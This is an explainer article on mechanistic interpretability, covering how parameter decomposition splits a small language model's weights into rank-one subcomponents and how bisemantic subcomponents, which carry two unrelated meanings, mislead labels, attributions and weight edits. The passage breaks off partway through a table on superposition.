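# Bisemantic subcomponents in neural networks: how one component carries two unrelated meanings, and how simplicity penalties separate them

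## How is a network split into subcomponents?

A bisemantic subcomponent is a small piece of a neural network's weights that takes part in two unrelated computations, often one when its activation is positive and the other when it is negative. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained network does by splitting it into pieces they can understand one at a time, so a piece with two jobs is a flaw in the decomposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) saw signs of such pieces while breaking a language model's weights into simple parts, and they added a penalty to their method to split them up.

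### Weights, activations and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms that list many times. These intermediate lists are called activations, and they differ from text to text. The weights are fixed by training and stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Multiplying a matrix by a list of activations gives a new list. Between some of these multiplications, the model applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without such functions, multiplying by several matrices in a row would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

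Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model that uses the standard architecture, the transformer. Its main list of activations holds 768 numbers at each position. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block carries information from earlier positions to later ones through six heads, each with its own pattern of which earlier positions to draw on. The MLP expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the nonlinear function to each, and shrinks the result back to 768. Each of those 3,072 numbers is the activation of one neuron.

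A list of 768 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. Its inner product with a second list measures, up to scale, how far the arrow extends in the direction given by the second list. The inner product is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being inside a quotation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the linear representation hypothesis among the field's core assumptions in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The hypothesis is, roughly, that features correspond to directions in activation space. Those directions need not line up with single neurons.

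### Neurons and heads as units of explanation

The obvious way to split a network is into its neurons, and some neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets. Many other neurons have no single clear meaning. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues of the image classifier ResNet50, in which one neuron was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and another on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Language models also have such neurons. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on splitting neurons into subunits, describes one neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and another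 that responds to both web styling code and conversational prose.

Units with several unrelated meanings are usually called polysemantic, and units with one meaning are called monosemantic. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are no more monosemantic than neurons, that whole layers look too coarse to be a network's natural parts, and that some representations may span several layers.

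Neurons can still be economical units for tracing one behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduce almost perfectly the model's preference for verb forms that agree with their subjects. That is as compact as the best result with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. But this doesn't show that each of those neurons has one meaning, because the benchmark consisted of four kinds of templated sentence, and the same neurons could be doing something quite different on other text.

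Sparse autoencoders and related methods are limited because they describe activations, which are the results of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the functions these methods fit have a different form from the original network, which makes it hard to relate their descriptions to the weights that do the computing. Parameter decomposition instead writes a trained network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which should be needed for any one input. Two earlier methods, attribution-based (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), were used mainly on toy models. Their successor is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which takes the V from "adversarial" because APD was already in use.

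### Rank-one matrices

The parts that VPD looks for are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix measures its input along a single direction and produces output along a single direction. Here is one with two rows and two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row on the far right, (1, −1), is the read direction, usually written $V$. The column (2, 1) is the write direction, $U$. For the input (3, 1), the inner product with the read direction is 3 − 1 = 2, so the matrix outputs twice the write direction, (4, 2). For (1, 1), the inner product is zero, so the output is zero. For (1, 3), the inner product is −2, so the output is (−4, −2), which lies on the same line as (4, 2) but on the opposite side of zero. Every output lies on this line, and the input affects only the output's size and sign.

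Doubling $U$ and halving $V$ would leave the matrix unchanged, so the inner product alone depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore multiply it by the length of the write vector. The result, the subcomponent activation, measures how strongly an input activates the subcomponent. In the example, the length is √5, and the activation is about 4.5 for the first input and −4.5 for the last.

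Most matrices need several such pieces. The two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every input untouched, has rank two and so takes at least two. One can split it along the horizontal and vertical axes, or equally well along the two diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

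Algebra alone gives no reason to choose either of the two splits over the other, or over the infinitely many others. The choice has to depend on what the network does with the matrix on real data.

The separation into reading and writing is useful for editing a model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, applied a variant of VPD to a twelve-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", as Python programmers do. They took two pairs of subcomponents specific to these lines and swapped the write directions within each pair, with some rescaling, but left the read directions unchanged. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text changed very little.

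### From weight matrix to subcomponents

VPD starts from a finished model and leaves its weights as they are. For each weight matrix $W$ it sets up a number of rank-one matrices, the subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c} U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections used to train networks, then adjusts all the read and write vectors. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between them (superposition), so a method limited to 768 subcomponents could not give each feature its own.

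The remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between the original weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Including it makes the sum exact by definition, but the decomposition would be misleading if $\Delta$ performed some of the network's computation. To guard against this, VPD penalizes the squares of $\Delta$'s entries and requires that the network always be able to work without it.

VPD must then determine whether the network can do without each subcomponent on each input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of weights that encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing that knowledge should not change the output on a prompt that has nothing to do with Paris. Removing a part, wholly or partly, to see whether the output changes is called ablation. Ablating every subcomponent at every position would take far too long, so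 VPD trains a second network to predict the results. For each subcomponent at each position in each text, this network outputs a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the subcomponent can be ablated there to any degree without affecting the model's output, and 1 means that it cannot.

A subcomponent can activate strongly on an input and still have little causal importance, because its effect may fade out in later layers.

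The second network is a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048. It receives the inputs to all 24 decomposed matrices at once and, unlike the language model, also has access to later positions in the text. Based on the sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has more than 500 million parameters, compared with 67 million for the language model. A network that large could do much of the language model's work itself by selecting which pieces to switch on and when. Much of the rest of the method makes sense as a precaution against this.

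### Masks and the reconstruction losses

The test of a set of causal importances is to ablate what they mark as unneeded and compare outputs. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m$, where 1 leaves it whole and 0 removes it:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

Here $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that comes from outside the second network. The mask is always 1 when the causal importance is 1, and equals $r$ when the causal importance is 0. A causal importance of 0.3 and an $r$ of 0.5 give a mask of 0.65. The second network therefore sets the minimum for each mask but cannot choose its exact value. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that if they trained with the causal importances themselves as the masks, almost perfect reconstruction would be trivial to reach and would not show that the subcomponents had captured any more of the model's computation.

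The masked subcomponents add up to new weight matrices, which differ at each position in the text. VPD runs the model with these matrices in place of the originals and measures how much its predictions change. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. Ideally, the divergence would be close to zero for every permitted setting of the masks. There are infinitely many settings, so VPD samples them in two ways.

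The stochastic reconstruction loss draws every $r$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It also randomly chooses how many of the 24 matrices to mask at each position, and leaves the others intact. SPD used this approach. Because the loss measures an average, a decomposition can do well on typical masks and still fail badly on particular ones. When the group trained without a further safeguard, a deliberate search could find masks that made the model's output worse than random.

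VPD therefore adds an adversarial reconstruction loss. A second optimiser adjusts the values of $r$ by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible, while the first trains the subcomponents and causal importances to keep the divergence small even with the resulting masks. The second optimiser makes three updates per training step and keeps its values of $r$ from one batch of text to the next. The two reconstruction losses have equal weight.

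Letting an optimiser choose masks freely, separately for each input, would make the test too strict. In a network with superposition, the circuits that an input does not use still each contribute a little noise, which mostly cancels because the signs are random. The optimiser could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, and so shift the network's output even when the decomposition is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch a choice of masks that does harm across many texts, so when they evaluate a finished decomposition, they make the optimiser use one value of $r$ per subcomponent for a whole batch. They leave open how much robustness is enough.

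### Why any combination must be removable

A simpler test, removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once and checking that the output is preserved, is too weak. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a counterexample. Their decomposition has a separate component for each training text, which produces the right output for that text and no other. Each component has a causal importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on all others. One last component, which is never important, makes the whole collection sum to the original weights. Each text then needs exactly one component, and the reconstruction is perfect. But this decomposition is a lookup table of the training data, which one could build without looking inside the network, so it explains nothing about how the network computes.

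The lookup table fails when the unneeded components can be present or absent in any combination. Random or adversarial masks will soon switch on a component made up for one text while the network is processing another, and this will ruin the output.

The same requirement also rules out a less obvious kind of false decomposition. A correct decomposition of the identity matrix from earlier needs two subcomponents for most inputs. A false one could have dozens, with read directions arranged like the spokes of a wheel and only the one nearest to the current input marked as important. This would reduce the number of important subcomponents from two to one, but random masks leave many of the others partly on, so the output is too large and points the wrong way.

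Requiring unneeded components to be harmless in any combination could also allow explanations of single predictions to be combined into explanations of whole kinds of text, and in principle of the entire model. If one set of components explains the model's behaviour on one text and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both texts, because each adds only harmless extras to the other. This seems the best argument for such a demanding criterion, though it holds only to the extent that the unneeded components are in fact harmless in any combination.

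### Keeping the needed set small

Nothing so far stops the second network from giving every subcomponent a causal importance of 1. All masks would then be 1 and the output would match almost exactly. The importance-minimality loss supplies the opposite pressure, by charging for causal importance wherever it occurs:

$$L_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT} \sum_{b,\,t} \; \sum_{l,\,c} \left( g^{l}_{b,t,c} \right)^{p}$$

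The sums run over the texts $b$ in a batch, the positions $t$ in each text, the weight matrices $l$ and the subcomponents $c$ of each matrix. The batch has $B$ texts of $T$ positions each, so dividing the total by $BT$ gives an average per position.

Ideally, the loss would minimise the number of subcomponents with a causal importance above zero, but a count changes in whole steps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. A small exponent $p$ makes the penalty close to a count, while a large one makes it easier to optimise, so VPD lowers $p$ steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At the start, a causal importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty. By the end, the same value adds about 0.4, and two subcomponents at 0.5 each add about 1.5, compared with 1 for a single subcomponent at full importance. The penalty then favours one fully important subcomponent over two half-important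 ones, and causal importances tend towards 0 or 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues found the weight on this loss to be among the most delicate settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstruction is poor, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents count as needed at once. The complete method has one more term, the frequency-minimality loss, which penalizes subcomponents more steeply the more often they are needed.

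### The decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It has 67 million parameters. More than half are in the table that translates between tokens and activations, which the decomposition leaves out. The remaining 28 million or so are in 24 weight matrices. Each layer has six of these, four in the attention block (query, key, value and output) and two in the MLP (up and down).

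VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for these matrices, a number chosen to exceed what it was likely to need, and trained for 400,000 steps. At the end, 9,972 were still in use, meaning their average causal importance exceeded one in a million. At a typical position in a text, about 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use, have a causal importance above zero.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | In use at the end | Needed at an average position |
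|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Whole model | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An average position needs 205 subcomponents, or about eight or nine for each of the 24 matrices, which could each have a rank of up to 768. The largest subcomponents consist of 3,840 numbers (768 for one vector and 3,072 for the other), so the 205 together hold fewer than 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices. They reproduce the original output only approximately. The network is tiny by the standards of current language models, but according to Vigouroux and Sharkey, it was still the largest that anyone had fully decomposed as of July 2026.

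## What is a bisemantic unit, and how does it mislead an interpreter?

A bisemantic unit, which can be a neuron or a subcomponent, has two unrelated jobs or responds to two unrelated kinds of input. In parameter decomposition, the term goes back to Bushnaq and colleagues, who credit Lee Sharkey, the project's leader, with identifying a "pathological bisemanticity of subcomponent activations" and say that this helped to motivate a penalty on complexity. According to a footnote in their paper, some subcomponents seemed to have several unrelated jobs, usually two, and which one they did depended on whether their activation was strongly positive or strongly negative. The footnote gives no count or example, and the group writes only of "indications". This is therefore an informed impression from people who had inspected many subcomponents, and it doesn't establish how common such units were.

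Suppose that a subcomponent has an activation of about +5 on closing brackets in code, about −5 on women's names, and close to zero on everything else. It pushes the output of its matrix about five units along its write direction at a bracket, and about five units the opposite way at a name. Later parts of the network could use these two pushes for unrelated purposes.

### The sign of an activation

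It is an accident of training whether the brackets come out positive and the names negative, or the reverse. Reversing both vectors of a subcomponent leaves its matrix unchanged:

$$(-U)(-V)^\top = U V^\top$$

In the earlier example, the read direction is (1, −1) and the write direction is (2, 1), so the input (3, 1) has an inner product of 2 with the read direction and produces the output (4, 2). Reversing both directions changes the inner product to −2, and −2 times (−2, −1) is still (4, 2). The activation, however, changes from about 4.5 to about −4.5. The sign of the activation is therefore arbitrary, and a negative activation does not indicate suppression.

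The relative sign does carry information. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) fall on opposite sides of zero under either convention, and the matrix produces opposite outputs for them. If one kind of text always falls on one side and an unrelated kind on the other, an interpreter has some reason to suspect that the subcomponent does two jobs.

Bushnaq and colleagues built this into their automatic labeller, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) that wrote a label of up to eight words for each of 10,000 subcomponents. For each subcomponent, the labeller received up to 30 randomly chosen passages in which its causal importance exceeded 0.1. The causal importance and signed activation were printed next to the relevant tokens. The labeller also received statistics on which tokens the subcomponent fires on and which tokens the model under study predicts there. Its instructions explained that the overall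 sign is arbitrary but that positive and negative clusters can correspond to two distinct roles.

Methods designed for neurons can often ignore the negative side, because the usual nonlinear functions push negative values towards zero. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) scores a neuron as follows:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{\text{largest}}}{\sum_{j:\, a_j > 0} a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation when feature $j$ is present at a strength of 1, and $a_{\text{largest}}$ is the largest such activation. The paper also adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to two scores 0.5. The paper generally calls a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. The sum leaves out negative values because, with some nonlinear functions, inactive neurons emit them. This makes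 sense for those neurons, but the subcomponent for brackets and names would score 1 because the sum would leave out its negative response to names.

### Two meanings or one contrast

Bisemantic units are polysemantic units with exactly two meanings. If the meanings differ in sign, they are the easiest kind to sort out, because grouping the examples by sign separates the meanings. Other polysemantic units can't be sorted out this way. One subcomponent in the first layer's MLP down matrix helps the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". It is active on female names and sentences about women, but also in various other contexts, perhaps particularly scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues call it apparently polysemantic and do not link its various uses to its sign.

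A subcomponent can also use both signs and have only one meaning, just as a Celsius thermometer gives positive and negative readings of one quantity. For example, in the second layer's value matrix, which helps determine what information the attention heads carry forward, one subcomponent has the label "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". Function words, such as "the" and "of", hold a sentence together, while content words carry its subject matter. This subcomponent is prominent, since for each of the layer's six heads it is among the five value subcomponents that align best with what the head reads. An output subcomponent in the same layer has a similar label, "structural and formatting markers vs content words".

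Such a label can fit either kind of unit. If later layers use the activation as a scale, so that raising it always favours one set of predictions and lowering it favours the alternatives, the subcomponent represents a single contrast. But if one later circuit responds only to the function words and an unrelated circuit responds only to the content words, the subcomponent is bisemantic, even though its label sounds like an opposition. To find out, one could ablate the subcomponent only where its activation is positive, then only where it is negative, and compare which predictions change.

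### Five criteria for having one meaning

Researchers do not agree on what it takes for a unit to have one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, it has a short description in ordinary language, it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or it cannot be split into smaller components. The same unit can pass under one and fail under another. Here is how the made-up subcomponent would fare, next to a subcomponent that represents a true contrast between function words and content words:

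| Criterion | Brackets at +5, women's names at −5 | Function words at one end, content words at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | Passes on each side alone, fails on both together | Passes on each side alone, fails on both together |
| Reliable detection | Passes for brackets | Passes for function words |
| Short description | Passes, with two phrases | Passes |
| Single causal role | Fails | Passes |
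| No useful split | Fails | Passes |

Several published measures correspond to the upper rows of this table. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes one for image models, the Monosemanticity Score, which tests whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble each other. A separate encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score is a weighted average of the similarities between pairs of images. Suppose the same idea were applied to text, and any two bracket passages had a similarity of 0.8, any two name passages also 0.8, and a bracket passage and a name passage only 0.1. With equal numbers of each and equal weights, about half of all pairs would be mixed, so the average over both sides would be about 0.45, compared with 0.8 for the brackets alone. A subcomponent that contrasts function words with content words could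 easily produce the same two figures, so a coherence measure can't distinguish the two subcomponents.

Detection has a different weakness. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) tests whether a feature for specific facts has high activations on those facts and low activations on others. If one applied this test to signed activations and ignored their size, an activation of −5 on names would count as low, and so as evidence for the bracket detector.

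A short description is also weak evidence that a unit has only one meaning, because it can mention two things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general form of tests that score descriptions. One model writes a description of a unit from some examples, a second model uses the description to predict the unit's activations on new examples, and the score is the improvement over an uninformed guess. Given a description that mentioned both brackets and women's names, the second model could predict the made-up subcomponent's activations almost perfectly. The paper therefore treats a good score as relevant evidence of monosemanticity but as "neither a logical consequence nor a sufficient proof" of it.

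According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a unit has to meet only two conditions to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. This seems right for bisemantic units, since the two conditions match the two rows of the table in which the subcomponents differ. These conditions also take the most work to check, because no collection of activating examples is enough to establish them.

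Whether a unit counts as bisemantic is partly a matter of choice, because the definition depends on "the chosen level of detail". One value subcomponent in Bushnaq and colleagues' model activates on words for position in time and, to a lesser extent, in space, such as "December", "2002", "South" and "far". These words share one meaning for a reader who thinks of position in general, but have two for a reader who wants to know how the model handles dates. A unit can also be well defined within the network and still seem to people to mix unrelated things. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the structure of the units it identifies does not alone guarantee that they match human categories, though it found that its more stable units tended to be more monosemantic.

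### Labels that cover only one meaning

The most common harm is an incomplete label. When Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown", they found that the second-largest direct contribution came from a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP down matrix. They noticed that this subcomponent also seems to matter when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other things, which its label did not mention. Two query subcomponents in the second layer tend to activate just after the first token of a text, and their labels left that out too.

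Chance alone will produce some of these gaps. Suppose a subcomponent's second meaning accounts for 5% of the places where it fires. The probability that 30 randomly chosen passages include no example of that meaning is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. For a meaning that accounts for 2%, the probability is about 55%. Telling the labeller to watch for opposite signs doesn't help if none of its examples has the opposite sign.

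An incomplete label can also mislead an interpreter who combines several units into a circuit. The subcomponent that is active on female names lies on the main path that carries information from "princess" to the prediction of "her". If its label had mentioned only the scientific contexts, this path would have looked like nonsense, or an interpreter might have invented a link between science and pronouns. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of two neurons that encode five features each, so that a single weight between them governs 25 connections between features. A weight between two bisemantic units governs four connections, and an interpreter who knows only one meaning of each unit would see only one of them.

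One remedy is to give each unit several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, does this for neurons and sparse autoencoder features. PRISM runs a large collection of web text through the model and picks 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a feature's activations. The usual practice is to take only the few strongest examples, which can easily all come from one meaning. PRISM then turns each excerpt into a list of numbers with a sentence encoder and sorts the excerpts into five clusters. For each cluster, a language model receives the 20 strongest excerpts, with the most active words in brackets, and summarises what they have in common.

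PRISM produces five descriptions of each feature, however many meanings the feature has. Kopf and colleagues estimate the number of meanings from the average similarity between the descriptions. If all five are about time, the feature probably has one meaning, and if they have little in common, it is polysemantic. In their example, PRISM produced very mixed descriptions of a neuron that earlier work had listed as possibly monosemantic.

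To check whether a description is accurate, they had a language model write ten texts about the concept and compared the feature's activations on these and on 1,000 random texts. The score is the proportion of pairs in which the text about the concept activates the feature more strongly. A description unrelated to the feature should score about 0.5.

| Features | Best method with one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
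|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, autoencoder features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, in which PRISM does well on neurons, but the best of five attempts has an advantage over a single attempt. With only ten test texts, the score of a worthless description varies by about 0.09 around 0.5, so the best of five worthless descriptions would average about 0.61. The neuron scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are above that, the first by a wide margin. If a feature has several meanings, though, most of its descriptions should do better than chance, so the average score is more relevant. It is clearly above 0.5 only for GPT-2 XL. Autoencoder features may score low partly because they are exactly zero on much of the text and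 the scoring formula gives no credit for ties.

The similarity scores need the same caution. Gemma Scope's features scored as the most monosemantic, but their descriptions were also the least accurate, and five inaccurate descriptions can resemble each other. In a small study, seven people rated the clusters of eight features, and their ratings largely agreed with PRISM's. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38, both indicating several meanings. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed number of clusters, the descriptions may leave out something important. Using more clusters improved the best description but made the average one worse.

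A more basic limitation of PRISM for bisemantic units is that it samples only the top of the activation range and uses only positive activations. It would give the subcomponent for brackets and names five descriptions, each of a different kind of bracket. This probably also matters for some of the units that Kopf and colleagues tested. In Llama models, the activation of an MLP neuron is the product of two numbers, one of which can take either sign, so a neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The obvious fix is to run the procedure separately at each end of the range.

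### Attributions that cancel

Interpreters also need to know which units influence which others. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate this with gradient attributions. For a source subcomponent $s$ and a target subcomponent $c$, the attribution at one position in a text is:

$$\text{attr}(s \to c) = \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_s} \cdot a_s \cdot g_s$$

The first factor is the gradient, which measures how much the target's activation $a_c$ would change if the source's activation $a_s$ changed slightly. Multiplying it by $a_s$ estimates the source's total contribution, and the causal importance $g_s$ removes sources that the model does not need at that position. For single prompts, the group also blocks gradients that pass through other subcomponents, so only direct effects count.

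On a single prompt, the sign of an attribution usefully shows whether the source raised or lowered the target. But when attributions are summed over a dataset, positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose the subcomponent for brackets and names has a causal importance of 1 at 100 brackets, where its activation is +5, and at 100 names, where its activation is −5, and that the gradient is always 0.4. Each bracket contributes +2 and each name −2, so the total is zero. An interpreter who ranked connections by the size of their totals would put this connection at the bottom, although the subcomponent is active at 200 positions.

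Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compute a variant that replaces the target's activation with its absolute value, and recommend it for strong interactions whose signed attributions may cancel. If the target in the example is positive at brackets and negative at names, all 200 contributions count as +2 and the total is 400. But the variant depends on the target changing sign along with the source. If other inputs keep the target positive at both, taking its absolute value changes nothing, and the total is still zero. Adding up the absolute values of the attributions would avoid the cancellation.

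Cancellation doesn't prove that a unit is bisemantic, since a true contrast between function words and content words would cancel in the same way. But an average of zero hides any difference between the two sides, and that difference is what an interpreter needs to see to understand a bisemantic unit.

A related problem affects the attention layers. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from an earlier one, producing a score that determines how much the current position draws on the earlier one. A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together raise or lower this score, depending on how their write directions align and on the signs of both activations. To summarize whether each pair usually raises or lowers attention, without relying on a particular text, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent the sign of its average activation at the positions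 where it is causally important.

This works well for a subcomponent that nearly always has the same sign. But a query subcomponent might have an activation of +5 on 60% of those positions and −5 on the other 40%. Its average is +1, so the summary treats it as positive everywhere. If the key keeps its sign, a pair that appears to raise attention would lower it 40% of the time. With an even split, the sign of the average would depend on which texts happened to be in the sample.

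### An edit that strikes both meanings

A mistaken interpretation causes mistakes in the model's behaviour when somebody edits the weights based on it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after the opening character of ":)", ";)" or "=)". Colons, semicolons and equals signs also occur in many other contexts, so the edit had to use the model's own ability to recognise the start of an emoticon rather than a fixed rule for these characters.

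The group found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP down matrix that activate on the first characters of emoticons and hardly at all elsewhere, even on the same characters. They chose one of the six, left its read direction alone and replaced its write direction:

$$U_{\text{new}} = -\alpha\, \frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}$$

The vector $u_o$ is the direction in the model's final activations that makes the token "o" more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's inner product with its input is negative on emoticons. For example, if the inner product is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited subcomponent contributes −2 times −3, or 6 units in the direction of "o".

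For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix. A LoRA adapter is a small trainable addition to a weight matrix whose original values stay fixed. Some adapters were trained on 10 examples and others on 947. The examples were passages in which the chosen subcomponent was causally important, with 20 tokens on either side. The adapters learned to predict "o" after the emoticon's first character while changing the predictions on the surrounding tokens as little as possible.

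Success meant a high probability of "o" at the positions where the subcomponent is active. The group measured side effects by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models, first on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and then on tokens from the whole dataset for which the subcomponent is not causally important. The manual edit worked, but adapters trained on 947 examples achieved a better trade-off on both measures. Compared with the manual edit, adapters trained on 10 examples did better on the surrounding tokens but worse on the dataset as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and the example cherry-picked, since they chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. They think such edits are most promising where labelled training data is scarce or where people want to understand the change.

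Now suppose the chosen subcomponent also had a second role at the opposite sign, with an inner product of +2 on years in academic citations. The original write direction would have helped the model predict what follows a year, perhaps a closing bracket. After the edit, the subcomponent no longer gives that help and instead pushes the output 6 units away from "o" (+2 × −3 = −6).

The push away from "o" would do little direct harm, because "o" is already very unlikely after a year. If its probability is one in ten thousand, lowering it further hardly changes the model's predictions, although the fourth layer would also receive the altered activations and might respond to them. Losing the help with citations probably does more harm. Because the two jobs have opposite signs, the edited model would only become somewhat worse at citations, which is easy to overlook. If both jobs had the same sign,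 it would start to write "o" after citation years, and anyone reading its output would notice.

The two measures of side effects would also mostly fail to detect this. The measure for the whole dataset excludes every token for which the subcomponent is causally important, including the citation years. The other measure covers the tokens around such positions but not the positions themselves, so it would detect the damage only where it spread to later tokens. The clearest symptom would be a disappointing success rate, because the citation years, where "o" never appears, would lower the average probability of "o". An editor who believed that the subcomponent dealt only with emoticons might respond by increasing $\alpha$, which would also increase the unwanted push.

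Choosing a different write direction would not solve the problem. A matrix with a single read direction gives opposite outputs for opposite inner products, so it must subtract on citation years whatever it adds on emoticons. To change only the emoticons, the editor would need a subcomponent whose read direction responds to emoticons but not to citation years.

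## Why do trained networks put unrelated meanings in one place?

A decomposition method can produce a bisemantic subcomponent by merging two meanings that the network represents separately. But the network may also have combined them during training, in which case even a good method will find them together. The best-studied reason networks combine unrelated meanings is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions.

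A space of 768 dimensions can contain at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so an inner product that measures one feature also picks up a little of some others. This interference does limited harm if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

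### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave what they believed to be the first unambiguous demonstration that neural networks do this. They trained tiny networks on artificial inputs, each a list of feature values. A feature's value was zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then reconstruct it:

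$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, called biases. ReLU is a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training minimised the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on features designated as more important.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on sparsity. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

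Storing two features in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair, works well because of the ReLU. If only one of the two is present, the readout for the other is negative, and the ReLU turns it into the correct answer, zero. A network without the ReLU can't remove these negative readouts, and it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, which corresponds to antipodal pairs.

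### Two features in one number

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest case, in which two features are each either 0 or 1 and occur independently with probability $p$. Suppose one is "closing bracket in code" and the other is "woman's name". The network stores both in a single number, equal to the bracket feature minus the name feature. It reads out the bracket by applying a ReLU to this number, and the name by applying a ReLU to the number with its sign reversed.

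| Bracket | Name | Stored number | Bracket as read out | Name as read out | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
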